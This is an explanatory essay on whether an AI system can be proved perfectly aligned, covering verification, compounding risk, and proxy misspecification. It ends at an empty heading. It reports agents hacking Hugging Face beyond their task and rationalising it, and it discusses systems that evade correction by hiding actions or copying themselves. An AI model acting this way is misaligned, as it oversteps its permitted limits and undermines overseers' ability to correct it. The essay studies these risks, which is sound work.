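# Can an AI system be proved perfectly aligned?

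## What would it mean to prove an AI system perfectly aligned?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is aligned if its behaviour and its aims both match what its designers or users intend. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, traces concern about alignment to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who put a purpose into a machine had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. Most alignment research tries to improve alignment by training systems on human judgements, testing them and monitoring them in use. Some researchers think this cannot be enough. They argue that a sufficiently capable system could do irreversible harm by going wrong once, so its alignment has to be perfect, and only a mathematical proof could give anyone grounds to believe that it is. Some of them expect such proofs to come within reach soon, while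 others hold that no proof is possible and that people should perhaps not build the systems at all. Some of the best-known pessimists about AI, however, deny ever asking for a proof.

### What a proof would be about

Proving an AI system perfectly aligned requires a specification, which is a precise written account of what the system must and must not do. Verification means proving that the system meets its specification. Testing means running the system on a sample of cases and looking at the results. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for several months and whose safeguards users got round within a day of its release. The evaluators' results may have been right for the inputs they tried, but the safeguards failed on other inputs, which a proof would also have had to cover.

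Another attraction of proofs is that they can be checked mechanically, even though finding them can be extremely hard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. Nobody has to trust, or even understand, the person or machine that found the proof.

A verifier can check some programs using only the code and the specification. Whether a sorting routine returns its list in order, for example, doesn't depend on the outside world. But most of what people want from an AI system concerns consequences, such as a rule that it must never do anything that leads to a person being harmed. Whether a command to a pump or an email to a stranger breaks that rule depends on what happens next. Somebody therefore has to supply a world model, a description of the system's surroundings that can be used to work out what its outputs lead to. Any proof about the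 system's effects assumes that this description is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues combine a specification, a world model and a verifier in a programme they call guaranteed safe AI, and they rank possible versions of each by how much safety it would give if it worked. Level 0 verifiers give no quantitative guarantee. Level 1 uses ad hoc tests, levels 4 and 5 use automated searches for inputs that make the system fail, and level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. A formal proof of safety sets that limit at zero, but only relative to the world model. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read. On the separate scale for specifications, the top level, level 7, encodes everything humans might want in all contexts. A proof of perfect alignment for a general-purpose system would need a specification close to that level and a world model that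 leaves out nothing relevant. Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect designers to achieve this. They write that a designer might model a sensor with the greatest rigour on their world-model scale but could not do the same for social phenomena.

### Noughts and crosses, and the open internet

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, gives about the simplest example of an AI system that people can verify outright, a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill the board, and only 5,478 of those can come up in a game. The specification might be that the program makes only legal moves and never loses, and the world model is the rules of the game.

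A verifier can check the program by tracing every game it could play from the empty board, following the program's chosen move on its turns and every legal reply on its opponent's. Each game ends within nine moves. If the program never makes an illegal move or loses in any of them, it meets its specification against every possible opponent, because the check covers every position that can arise against the program.

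Even here, the proof shows only that the program meets its specification. Suppose a parent wanted a program that sometimes lets a six-year-old win. The verified program will never do that, and no amount of checking against the same specification would reveal the problem. This is misspecification, a gap between what the specification requires and what people wanted.

Yampolskiy generalizes from cases like this one. He argues that designers could in theory find and counteract every mistake a narrow AI system might make, because its space of choices is finite, but that nobody could completely debug or test a general system, because its space is unlimited. An essay in Scientific American also argues from size and calls alignment "a fool's errand". It notes that chess, with only 64 squares, allows more possibilities than there are atoms in the universe, and that ChatGPT, with roughly 100 billion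 simulated neurons, is vastly more complicated than chess.

Numbers of this kind rule out checking cases one at a time, but a proof may still be possible because it need not go case by case. For example, the short proof that two even numbers add up to an even number covers infinitely many pairs. Similarly, a programmer could prove, without checking individual positions, that a chess program never makes an illegal move. Such a proof requires an exact description of the cases, which the rules of chess provide.

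An agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions on its own towards a goal) has no rulebook of that sort when it has internet access. Someone who sends an agent out to book travel or repair software cannot list everything it will run into, which might include a website that went up yesterday, a person who is lying, other agents or an unnoticed server fault. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) connects this with developers' use of machine learning, in which a system picks up its behaviour from data. Developers use it because they cannot write down the rules that real-world behaviour requires, as they would have to for an ordinary program. They may still be able to write down a short list of prohibitions, but the prohibitions people care about tend to contain words like "harm" and "cause". Dalrymple and colleagues, who would like to formalise these words, concede that neither is easy to define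 formally in general.

A recent incident illustrates the difficulty. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company outside their assigned task. One agent's output described the exploit as "outside intended scope" but recommended continuing, on the grounds that the task was impossible and other agents were already doing the same. METR called this a misalignment incident. The rule the agents broke, that they should leave other people's systems alone, is easy to state in English. To prove in advance that an agent will obey it, a verifier would need a definition that covers every route by which the agent could reach such a system, including those no one has discovered.

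### Four things "perfect" can mean

People who talk about a perfectly aligned AI system conflate four claims: that its aims contain no errors, that none of its actions are errors, that both will always be true, and that people can be certain of all this.

The claim about aims is closest to the definition of alignment in Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano adds that "aligned" does not mean "perfect", and compares the system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or fail to see that an action has a bad side effect. If the assistant buys apples because they believe the operator likes them, but the operator really prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake and is still aligned. In Christiano's terms, more knowledge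 would make the assistant better without making them more aligned.

Freedom from error in action is a much stronger requirement, since the system must also be right about the world. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help becomes dangerous. The system's aims were good, and the fact that would have changed its decision may not have existed when it acted. Harmless behaviour also doesn't prove that a system's aims are good, since a system with bad aims may go years without an occasion to do harm.

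Alignment can also change over time, because a system may go on learning and its developers may retrain it. In a thought experiment by Yampolskiy, someone clones a human being. The two copies start with the same values, but those values begin to diverge as soon as the copies separate, because their experiences differ. Similarly, two systems whose values match perfectly now may not match later. Human values can change too. Großmann points out that views common a few decades ago are now widely unacceptable, and that AI systems may themselves shift the values by which people judge them.

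Certainty differs in kind from the other three because it concerns what people know about the system. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) distinguishes a world where artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks) merely turns out to be safe from one where humanity has extremely high confidence that it is safe. Yampolskiy goes further, claiming that even if someone could build a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. Whether or not that is right, a system could be perfectly aligned without anyone being in a position to know it. For example, a company might train a network that would never do anything its users did not intend, while any proof of this was too long for anybody to find. The lack of a proof is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a flaw.

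A system can also be proved aligned without being perfectly aligned if the specification or the world model is wrong, or if the hardware does not behave as the proof assumes. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning to readers about some code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it".

For the argument about proof, perfect alignment has to mean that the system would not violate the intended aims in any situation it could meet, for as long as it runs. This definition covers the system's conduct and its future as well as its aims. A proof would add certainty, which is not part of the definition.

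### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument for demanding a proof, and for despairing of one, goes like this:

1. A very capable system must not fail even once.
2. Only a proof could justify relying on it not to fail.
3. The system will meet situations that its designers did not foresee, so the proof must cover those situations too.
4. No such proof can be had.

If all four are true, nobody can be justified in relying on a very capable system.

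"Fail" in premise 1 has to mean catastrophic failure, the kind from which people cannot recover and so cannot learn. A badly worded e-mail does not count. Yampolskiy writes that where the survival of humanity is at stake there is "no such thing as partial safety". On this reading, the premise requires less than perfect alignment. A system could misjudge its users' wishes every day and still meet the requirement, provided none of the misjudgements was catastrophic. The specification would then have to describe catastrophes rather than everything people want. Writers on both sides shift between this reading and one in which any misalignment counts as failure.

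Tegmark and Omohundro support premise 2 by arguing that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find a vulnerability and exploit it. In support of premise 3, Dalrymple and colleagues say that designers should simply assume conditions will change after release, partly because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. Yampolskiy collects impossibility results from many fields in support of premise 4. A more recent paper, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), gives a theorem that no universal procedure can certify the safety of a highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and tractably. The theorem is about general methods, so it leaves open whether someone could prove one particular system safe.

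The conclusion concerns reliance, so an argument for a ban must add that a very capable system would be dangerous even to people who did not rely on it, or that people would rely on it anyway once it existed. Yampolskiy comes close to supporting a ban, asking for limited moratoriums and partial bans to be considered, and suggests collections of powerful but narrow systems as a substitute for a single general one. Großmann accepts that no guarantee will hold across open-ended use, and that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough, but emphasizes making institutions more resilient. Others respond to the same four premises by concluding that premise 1 or premise 2 must be too strict.

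Tegmark and Omohundro deny premise 4. They call proof the only path to guaranteed control of AGI and expect AI that writes proofs to make it feasible soon. Premise 3 demands that a proof cover everything beforehand, but *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) instead proposes agents that keep refining a formally analysable world model as they meet new conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues relax premise 1 by letting society set a tolerable frequency of harm per year and asking developers to show that a system stays below it. The essay *what is it to solve the alignment problem* also loosens the standard, by defining a solution without assuming that AI systems are aligned in the strong sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disowns premise 2 in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He says that alignment is lethally difficult even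 by a standard that does not require provable alignment, an exact match with human values or certainty that an AI will not kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* in the online supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept premise 4 but reject premise 2. They write that a proof about an AI's behaviour in the real world is probably impossible even in principle, and that society is right to take justified risks without one. They still want people to stop building superintelligence, because they expect disaster as the normal result of present methods, not as a remote possibility that a proof might exclude.

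## Why might a single failure be too many?

The argument for proof begins with the premise that a very capable AI system must not fail even once. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, defend this premise by contrasting AI safety with cybersecurity. A company that loses customer records to a hacker can fix the flaw and carry on, so cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks. They argue that a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any person) is either under control or not, and that people who lose control of one get no second chance. AI safety must therefore prevent every attack from succeeding.

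They also think this is impossible. Their "Fundamental Theorem of Security" states that every security system will eventually fail: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." They don't prove this, but support it with a long list of picked locks, forged signatures and hacked computers, and a timeline of AI failures from 1959 to 2016 that includes a false alarm of nuclear attack in 1983. These examples can't establish that every system fails, and the verified noughts-and-crosses program is a small exception. But nobody has a comparable check for a general-purpose system, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker conclude that people will at best have a "probabilistically safe system".

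Yampolskiy later wrote that "safer AI" of this sort is the most anyone can hope for, but is not safe enough when humanity's existence is at stake. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects that people will eventually have to face it as technology progresses. They may get several attempts at controlling weaker systems, but only one at controlling a superintelligence.

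### One critical try

The lack of a second chance is central to Yudkowsky's case. He argues that above some level of capability, a misaligned system kills everyone, so people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" at that level. They can study weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot learn from an error that kills them. He thinks that with unlimited retries, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

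Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the idea of a first critical try to the first point, if there ever is one, when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Developers can still learn from failures before that point. For example, they might catch an AI system attempting to take over. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that the first critical try has to succeed, but complains that Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant that people can learn nothing from experiments and earlier failures. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* includes a related point from Sam Marks, that AI systems may start deceiving people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to practise.

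People sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Carlsmith gives the example of the moon landing, which engineers prepared for in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough to the real one. He says much of the worry about AI is that developers cannot do the same. Yudkowsky supports this worry by arguing that some problems may first appear only at dangerous levels of capability. For example, a system too weak to take over has never had to choose whether to do so.

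Having only one try does not by itself require the risk to be zero. Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI system that carried out some pivotal engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He would accept that much risk because he thinks present methods make everyone's death close to certain. Anyone who has an operation under general anaesthetic also accepts a small risk of an irreversible outcome. Repetition is a stronger reason to demand zero failures, since people would run these systems for a long time and have them do a great many things.

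### How small risks add up

Suppose an AI system fails with probability p on each action, and suppose its failures are independent, so that the result of one action has no bearing on the next. The chance that it gets through n actions without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a million per action, a million actions give a 63% chance of at least one failure, and ten million give more than 99.99%. The same formula applies to yearly risks. A civilisation with a constant 0.1% risk of destruction per year has a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and zero chance of lasting for ever.

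The cryptographer Martin Hellman made this argument about nuclear deterrence during the Cold War. In *Nuclear War*, he imagines someone playing Russian roulette every day with a 600-chambered revolver. The player has only about a 5% chance of dying in the first month and can expect to live a hundred times as long as with six chambers, but will still eventually be shot. Hellman concludes that halving the number of nuclear weapons would not make war any less inevitable, and that people have to stop playing. In his later course notes, *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012), he cautions students against adding the risks together, since a 1% yearly risk over 100 years comes to about 63%, not 100%.

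The assumption that failures are independent matters. Suppose developers think there is a 1% chance that their system has a flaw that makes it fail once in every 10,000 actions, and a 99% chance that it has no flaw and never fails. Their estimate of the failure probability for any single action is still one in a million. But the chance of at least one failure in a million actions is about 1%, instead of the 63% it would be if failures were independent, because the risk lies almost entirely in whether the flaw exists. Copies of one AI model are closer to this case than to independence, since they share whatever flaws the model has. If the main danger is that developers build the system wrong, running it for longer adds little risk. But retraining, new surroundings and the building of successors can each bring a new chance of error, and then risk accumulates again.

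Großmann argues that rare failures dominate when people use AI systems on a large scale, because of repeated exposure, amplification and change over time. If people use a system 100 million times a day and it fails once in a million uses, it fails about 100 times a day. A system that can copy itself could also spread a single deviation to many others. Over time, competition may favour systems that persist or perform well, even if that makes them less aligned.

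Repeated exposure by itself produces many separate failures, most of which may be minor, and Großmann agrees that many applications do not need perfect behaviour. These failures lead to a catastrophe only if they combine or one of them grows. Großmann's other two reasons are meant to explain how this could happen, as is his point about thresholds. Public bodies can handle comments and applications as long as these take people time to write, but AI could make them so quick to write that they overwhelm the system. Großmann answers the objection that alignment only has to prevent catastrophes by saying that it assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance. That is a good reason not to dismiss small failures, but it does not show how often they turn into large ones.

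### When the risk shrinks

A constant risk makes failure certain in the long run, but a shrinking risk need not. Let pₜ be the risk of destruction in year t for a civilisation that has survived until then. Its chance of surviving n years is the product

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) uses this product to show that it is mathematically possible for something to survive for ever even if every year carries some risk. As long as no yearly risk reaches 100%, the product stays above zero exactly when the yearly risks have a finite sum. For example, a 1% risk that halves each year adds up to 2% over all time (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on). This leaves about a 98% chance of surviving for ever, roughly the same as the chance of surviving two years at a constant 1% risk.

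| Risk of destruction in year t | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1% divided by t | 95% | 93% | 0 |
| 1% divided by t² | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1%, halving every year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The second row shows that a falling risk can still make eventual destruction certain if it falls too slowly. But in that case the chance of survival would stay above one half for roughly 10³⁰ years. For anyone who cares about the next few thousand years, the total risk over that period matters more than whether the sum over all future years is finite.

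Backup copies are one way to make a risk fall fast enough. Eubanks imagines a hard drive with a 50% chance of failing each year. Its owner adds one drive a year, keeps them all in separate places and replaces any that fail, so the data disappear only if every drive fails in the same year. The risk of losing the data halves each year, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, and the data have about a 29% chance of lasting for ever. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) proves that far fewer copies are enough, because the number only has to grow with the logarithm of time. For example, if each copy has a 1% chance of being lost per year, an owner could keep one copy for the first nine years, two until year 99, three until year 999 and so on. The data would have about a 90% chance of lasting for ever.

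These results depend on the copies failing independently. Eubanks points out that if there is any constant chance of something destroying all the copies at once, such as a giant comet hitting the planet, the chance of long-run survival goes back to zero. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared risks to dominate in practice.

A bigger problem for AI safety is that adding more AI systems can raise the risk. A backup scheme fails only if every copy fails, but if any one of many AI systems could cause a catastrophe, only one has to go wrong. Yampolskiy accordingly holds that several AI systems are harder to make safe than one. Redundancy helps when the extra parts are safeguards that can each stop a failure alone. Two safeguards that each miss 1% of failures would together miss one in 10,000 if their misses are independent.

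### What digital error correction can do

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that digital error correction could preserve an AI system's values almost without error for millions or billions of years. Error correction involves storing several copies of the same information and continually repairing any damage to them.

Suppose a computer's memory flips each stored bit (a 0 or a 1) with a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per day. Over a billion years, a single bit has only about a 0.4% chance of never flipping. Now suppose the computer stores every bit three times and once a day resets all three copies to the majority value. A bit is permanently corrupted only if two of its copies flip on the same day. In a petabyte of data, which is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, this would still happen to about two million bits in a billion years. With five copies, three would have to flip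 on the same day, and the whole petabyte would have about a 99.99% chance of surviving a billion years without an error.

Going from three copies to five therefore takes less than twice the storage and makes lasting errors about 20 billion times rarer. If the number of copies stays fixed, the yearly risk is constant and failure is eventually certain, but the wait is so long that this hardly matters. These figures depend on someone continuing to replace worn-out hardware and on the flips being independent.

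Error correction of this kind preserves the stored values, including any mistakes in them. It also does not ensure that values that worked well in one century will lead to good actions in the next. A majority vote works on bits because the correct value is known to be the original one, and because random flips in different copies are largely independent. Neither condition holds for judgements about whether an action was harmful, at least when the judges are copies of the same model. So error correction can nearly eliminate random corruption as a cause of misalignment, but it does little about wrong aims or unfamiliar situations.

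In those cases, the risk would most plausibly fall because developers learn from smaller failures, as Christiano and Carlsmith describe. Each fault that developers find and repair should lower the risk in later years. But more capable systems raise the risk, and we can't tell from the arithmetic which effect is larger.

### The climb argument

If failure really is certain, safety measures may do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, illustrate this with a rock climber who is bound to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not stop her falling, but it will let her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. The onlooker should therefore refuse. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

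1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people should not make AI safer. A failure here means an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is highly implausible, and they ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They do not extend the argument to every safety measure, since sterilising a scalpel, for instance, does not obviously make scalpels more dangerous over time.

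Cappelen and colleagues use the term "optimists" for opponents who reject premise 1 because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Their reply is that safety faces a "perfection barrier". Hitting a bullseye that takes up a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the middle tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Causing damage doesn't require such precision. They also argue that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, which they call "bottlenecking", and that even if safety and danger stay roughly level, chance fluctuations will eventually put danger ahead.

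The barrier is real for some tasks but not for all. Error correction becomes far more reliable with modest extra resources, as the petabyte example shows, because its errors are independent and easy to recognise. Bottlenecking gives premise 1 better support. If human fallibility keeps the yearly risk above some fixed level, the accumulated risk makes failure certain for anyone who keeps running such systems forever. But several independent safeguards together can be more reliable than any one of them can be alone, and people can also stop running the systems. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to think failure is likely, which is a weaker claim than premise 1.

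The argument still has force without certainty, however. Suppose that AI without safety measures is sure to fail early and kill 10,000 people, while AI with them might fail later and kill a million. If each scenario involves at most one failure, the measures reduce the expected number of deaths only if they bring the chance of failure below 1%. Safety measures therefore have to cut the probability of failure by a larger factor than the damage grows, and optimists need a reason to expect this. Cappelen and colleagues accept in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, their argument holds only up to the point where a failure might cause that much damage, although they suggest that AI could do worse than kill everybody. Once a failure would kill everyone, delaying it gives people more years to live.

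Another reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call mitigation, is to limit the damage when an AI system fails. They doubt that this will keep up with growing danger, because undoing damage can take even finer control than preventing it, much as throwing a stone into a pond is far easier than cancelling the ripples. They also worry that mitigation may postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.

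Holists, by contrast, object to looking only at the first failure. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Somebody who can save only the village should do so, even though this makes the first attack a bigger one. Cappelen and colleagues respond that AI may be different, because losing the village might lead people to take precautions that save the town. Whether early disasters with AI would have this effect is an empirical question. Other holists hope that a severe first failure would teach people more, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that their argument applies again to every later climb. Still others think that the benefits of AI outweigh even the final disaster, and the reply to them is that nobody can be confident of this.

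### Failures that people can undo

The case for zero failures often moves from "the system will fail" to "people will not recover". The probability of catastrophe per action is really a product of two factors:

(chance of a failure per action) × (chance that people cannot undo the failure).

If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of failing and every failure is catastrophic, a million actions give a 63% chance of catastrophe. If each failure has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 0.1%, although the chance of at least one failure is still 63%. After a billion actions, the chance of catastrophe is back to 63%. Making failures less likely to be catastrophic therefore lengthens the time before a catastrophe becomes likely, but does not by itself make the system safe in the long run.

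Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that because every security system eventually fails, AI safety cannot tolerate any failures. This requires the second factor to be close to one, which they assume when they call control of a superintelligence binary. The factor can be low for weaker systems, since the false alarm of 1983, which is in their own timeline, did not start a war. In Yudkowsky's argument the second factor is one by definition, because a try counts as critical only if failing it is fatal. He has to show that such a try will come. In the climb argument, a failure that kills 10,000 people is terrible but leaves humanity able to respond, and the argument needs premise 2 to get from there to Armageddon.

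Some developers work directly on the second factor. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that, even without a solution to alignment, developers of early AGI systems could learn to catch and fix misalignment. The name refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would make it a top priority to build and test safeguards that let them change course if they found they had deployed a misaligned model. The break-in at Hugging Face was a misalignment failure that people noticed and investigated, so such failures can be recoverable at present.

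The two factors are not independent, though. A safeguard that catches 99% of ordinary errors may catch a much smaller share of the failures in which a capable system tries to avoid correction by hiding what it does or copying itself elsewhere. For those failures, the second factor could be close to one even if its average over all failures is tiny. An estimate of catastrophic risk therefore has to treat these failures separately, and a long record of harmless mistakes is weak evidence of how often they will occur.

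## Would slightly wrong values be catastrophic?

A system can pursue its aims without making mistakes and still do harm because the aims are slightly wrong. How much harm it does depends on the kind of error in the aims and on how hard the system pursues them.

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives the classic argument that slightly wrong values would be catastrophic. It argues that losing a single value can take away nearly all the worth of the rest, and gives three examples. The first is a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the dislike of repetition. If it controlled the future, it might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. The second mind seeks the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third makes real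 discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is not sure that this third mind is possible.

He writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but he thinks several different errors would each do so. He has also compared the problem to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the right person.

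Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, doubts that slightly wrong values would be catastrophic. She points out that the usual examples involve someone writing down a description of value and leaving out a whole item, which is not how machine learning tends to fail. A person describing a human face in words may forget to mention nostrils, but a modern system that has learned from photographs produces faces that are only slightly off and still very face-like. She expects the errors in learned values to be similarly mild. One commenter replied that a system maximising a learned model of human morality would find and exploit the model's bugs.

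Grace also notes that the examples assume an AI system that takes over the world abruptly and keeps the same values forever. If AI instead becomes a growing part of a world in which people can still modify and replace it, the outcome depends on how strongly its errors push the world off course compared with how quickly people can correct them. Companies and political processes already pursue aims that differ from broad human values, and laws and social pressure keep them roughly in check. She finds that alarming too, but does not think imperfectly aligned AI would obviously be worse. She sees these as empirical questions about the sizes of different effects.

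### Leaving something out

Suppose two goods, x and y, share 100 units of some resource, and their true value to people is ln x + ln y. The logarithm gives each good diminishing returns. Doubling the amount of a good always adds about 0.69, so each extra unit adds less value than the one before. The best split is 50 units each, with a value of about 7.82.

Now suppose a system maximises ln x alone as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Every unit it moves from y to x raises the proxy, so it keeps moving units until none are left in y.

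| Units of x | Units of y | Proxy (ln x) | True value (ln x + ln y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.00 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | −4.61 |

When the system cuts y from 1 unit to 0.01, the proxy gains about 0.01 and the true value drops by about 4.6. The true value can fall without limit, because ln y goes to minus infinity as y approaches zero.

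Early results can make a flawed proxy look good. If the system starts with 10 units of x and 90 of y, the true value rises from 6.80 to 7.82 as the system moves the first 40 units from y to x. The value then falls, and is back at 6.80 when x reaches 90.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but physical limits force trade-offs between them. The human gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot raises the proxy as far as those limits allow. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by giving up a little of it and putting the freed resources into an attribute the proxy covers, so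 the world would not yet have settled.

An attribute at its minimum is not necessarily a disaster, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which it is. The robot will eventually push utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy and every method of optimisation if, for each level of utility, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. They show that diminishing returns like those in the example are enough, given some technical conditions.

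The theorem does not apply if one good can fully replace the other. If the true value were x + y, the system could move everything into x and the total would still be 100. The size of the loss also depends on how low each attribute can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends online content, where true value is the sum of ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers' proxy covers only revenue and engagement. As the system optimises the proxy, true value rises at first, then levels off and falls. But if no attribute can go below zero, the best arrangement gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20, and the proxy's optimum gives about 7.1 to each of two attributes, for a total of 14.1. That 30% loss is bad but not catastrophic. The loss is unlimited only if the omitted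 good is one that people cannot do without, such as breathable air, and the system keeps optimising until almost none of that good is left.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the set-up prevent the loss, such as requiring the robot to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was. If the proxy matches true utility while those attributes are held fixed, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. For example, a system that started with 10 units of x, 20 of y and 70 spare could add only the spare units to x, and would finish with 80 of x and 20 of y. They concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

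Another change lets the human replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing. In the worst case, the robot destroys a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny gain on the proxy before the human can react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. But if the robot never wastes resources, the human can secure steady improvement by always choosing a proxy made up of the attributes that matter most at the time. For example, starting from 10 units of x and 90 of y, the human would ask for more x and stop the robot at 50 of each. The robot must change the world slowly relative to how fast the human reacts, and it must not interfere with the human's ability to change the proxy. Combining frequent proxy updates with a ban on changing any attribute outside the proxy leads to the best possible state.

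These proofs assume that the human can see the state of the world and knows how much each attribute matters in it. Real overseers would struggle with both, especially for a good that nobody thought to monitor.

### Getting the weights wrong

A proxy can also include everything and weigh it incorrectly. Suppose the system maximises 0.51 ln x + 0.49 ln y. It then picks 51 units of x and 49 of y, and the true value is only about 0.0004 below the maximum. In general, if the weights are w and 1 − w, the system picks 100w units of x and 100(1 − w) of y, and the loss in true value is

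−ln(4w(1 − w)).

The loss is 0.04 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, about 1 with 0.9 and 0.1, and about 5.5 with 0.999 and 0.001. It grows without limit as the larger weight approaches 1. So leaving a good out is the extreme case of giving it too little weight, and there is no sharp line between the two. Near the correct weights, though, the loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors cause very little loss.

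*On the fragility of values* draws a similar contrast, holding that values are fragile when someone first defines them but fairly robust once fully spelled out. Let U be the true utility, and suppose a system maximises U + W, where W is an error between 0 and 1. The system will never choose an option whose true utility is more than 1 below the best available, because W cannot make up a bigger difference. If 1 is small on the scale of U, the result will be good. Omitting y from the proxy amounts to adding an error of −ln y, which is unbounded.

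This seems to support Grace, since learned values are more likely to weigh things slightly wrongly than to leave them out. However, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example where a small error in weighting produces the worst possible outcome. The error is mistaking a means for an end, which is a natural mistake for a machine to make. For instance, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream because vegetables are healthy, but her AI assistant concludes that she likes the taste. It will then cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

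In their example, an agent moves between three states. It starts in a waiting state, where the reward is 0. Say that at each step it has a 1% chance of moving from there to a chore, where the reward is −1. It can then stay at the chore or go straight on to a prize worth 1,000, after which it returns to waiting. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step. Now suppose that the agent's reward function mistakenly gives the chore a reward of 50, a twentieth of the prize, because people value the chore for what it leads to. Under that function, staying at the chore forever earns 50 per step, compared with about 10 for going round. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest that any policy can get.

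With these numbers, crediting the chore with less than about 9.9 would have done no harm. But Marklund and colleagues prove that confusing means with ends to any fixed degree, however slight, leads to the harmful outcome if the prize is big enough and the wait long enough. They also prove that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can cause this confusion, because people choose between situations partly by what they expect to follow from them.

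A small error is harmless in the two-good example because diminishing returns make the best split shift gradually as the weights change. In the three-state example, repeating the chore has no diminishing returns, so once the error passes a threshold, the agent switches abruptly from the best policy to the worst. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the real reward is rare and a step towards it is easy to repeat. They think many real environments are like this, but their theorem covers only the one example.

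### Errors at the extremes

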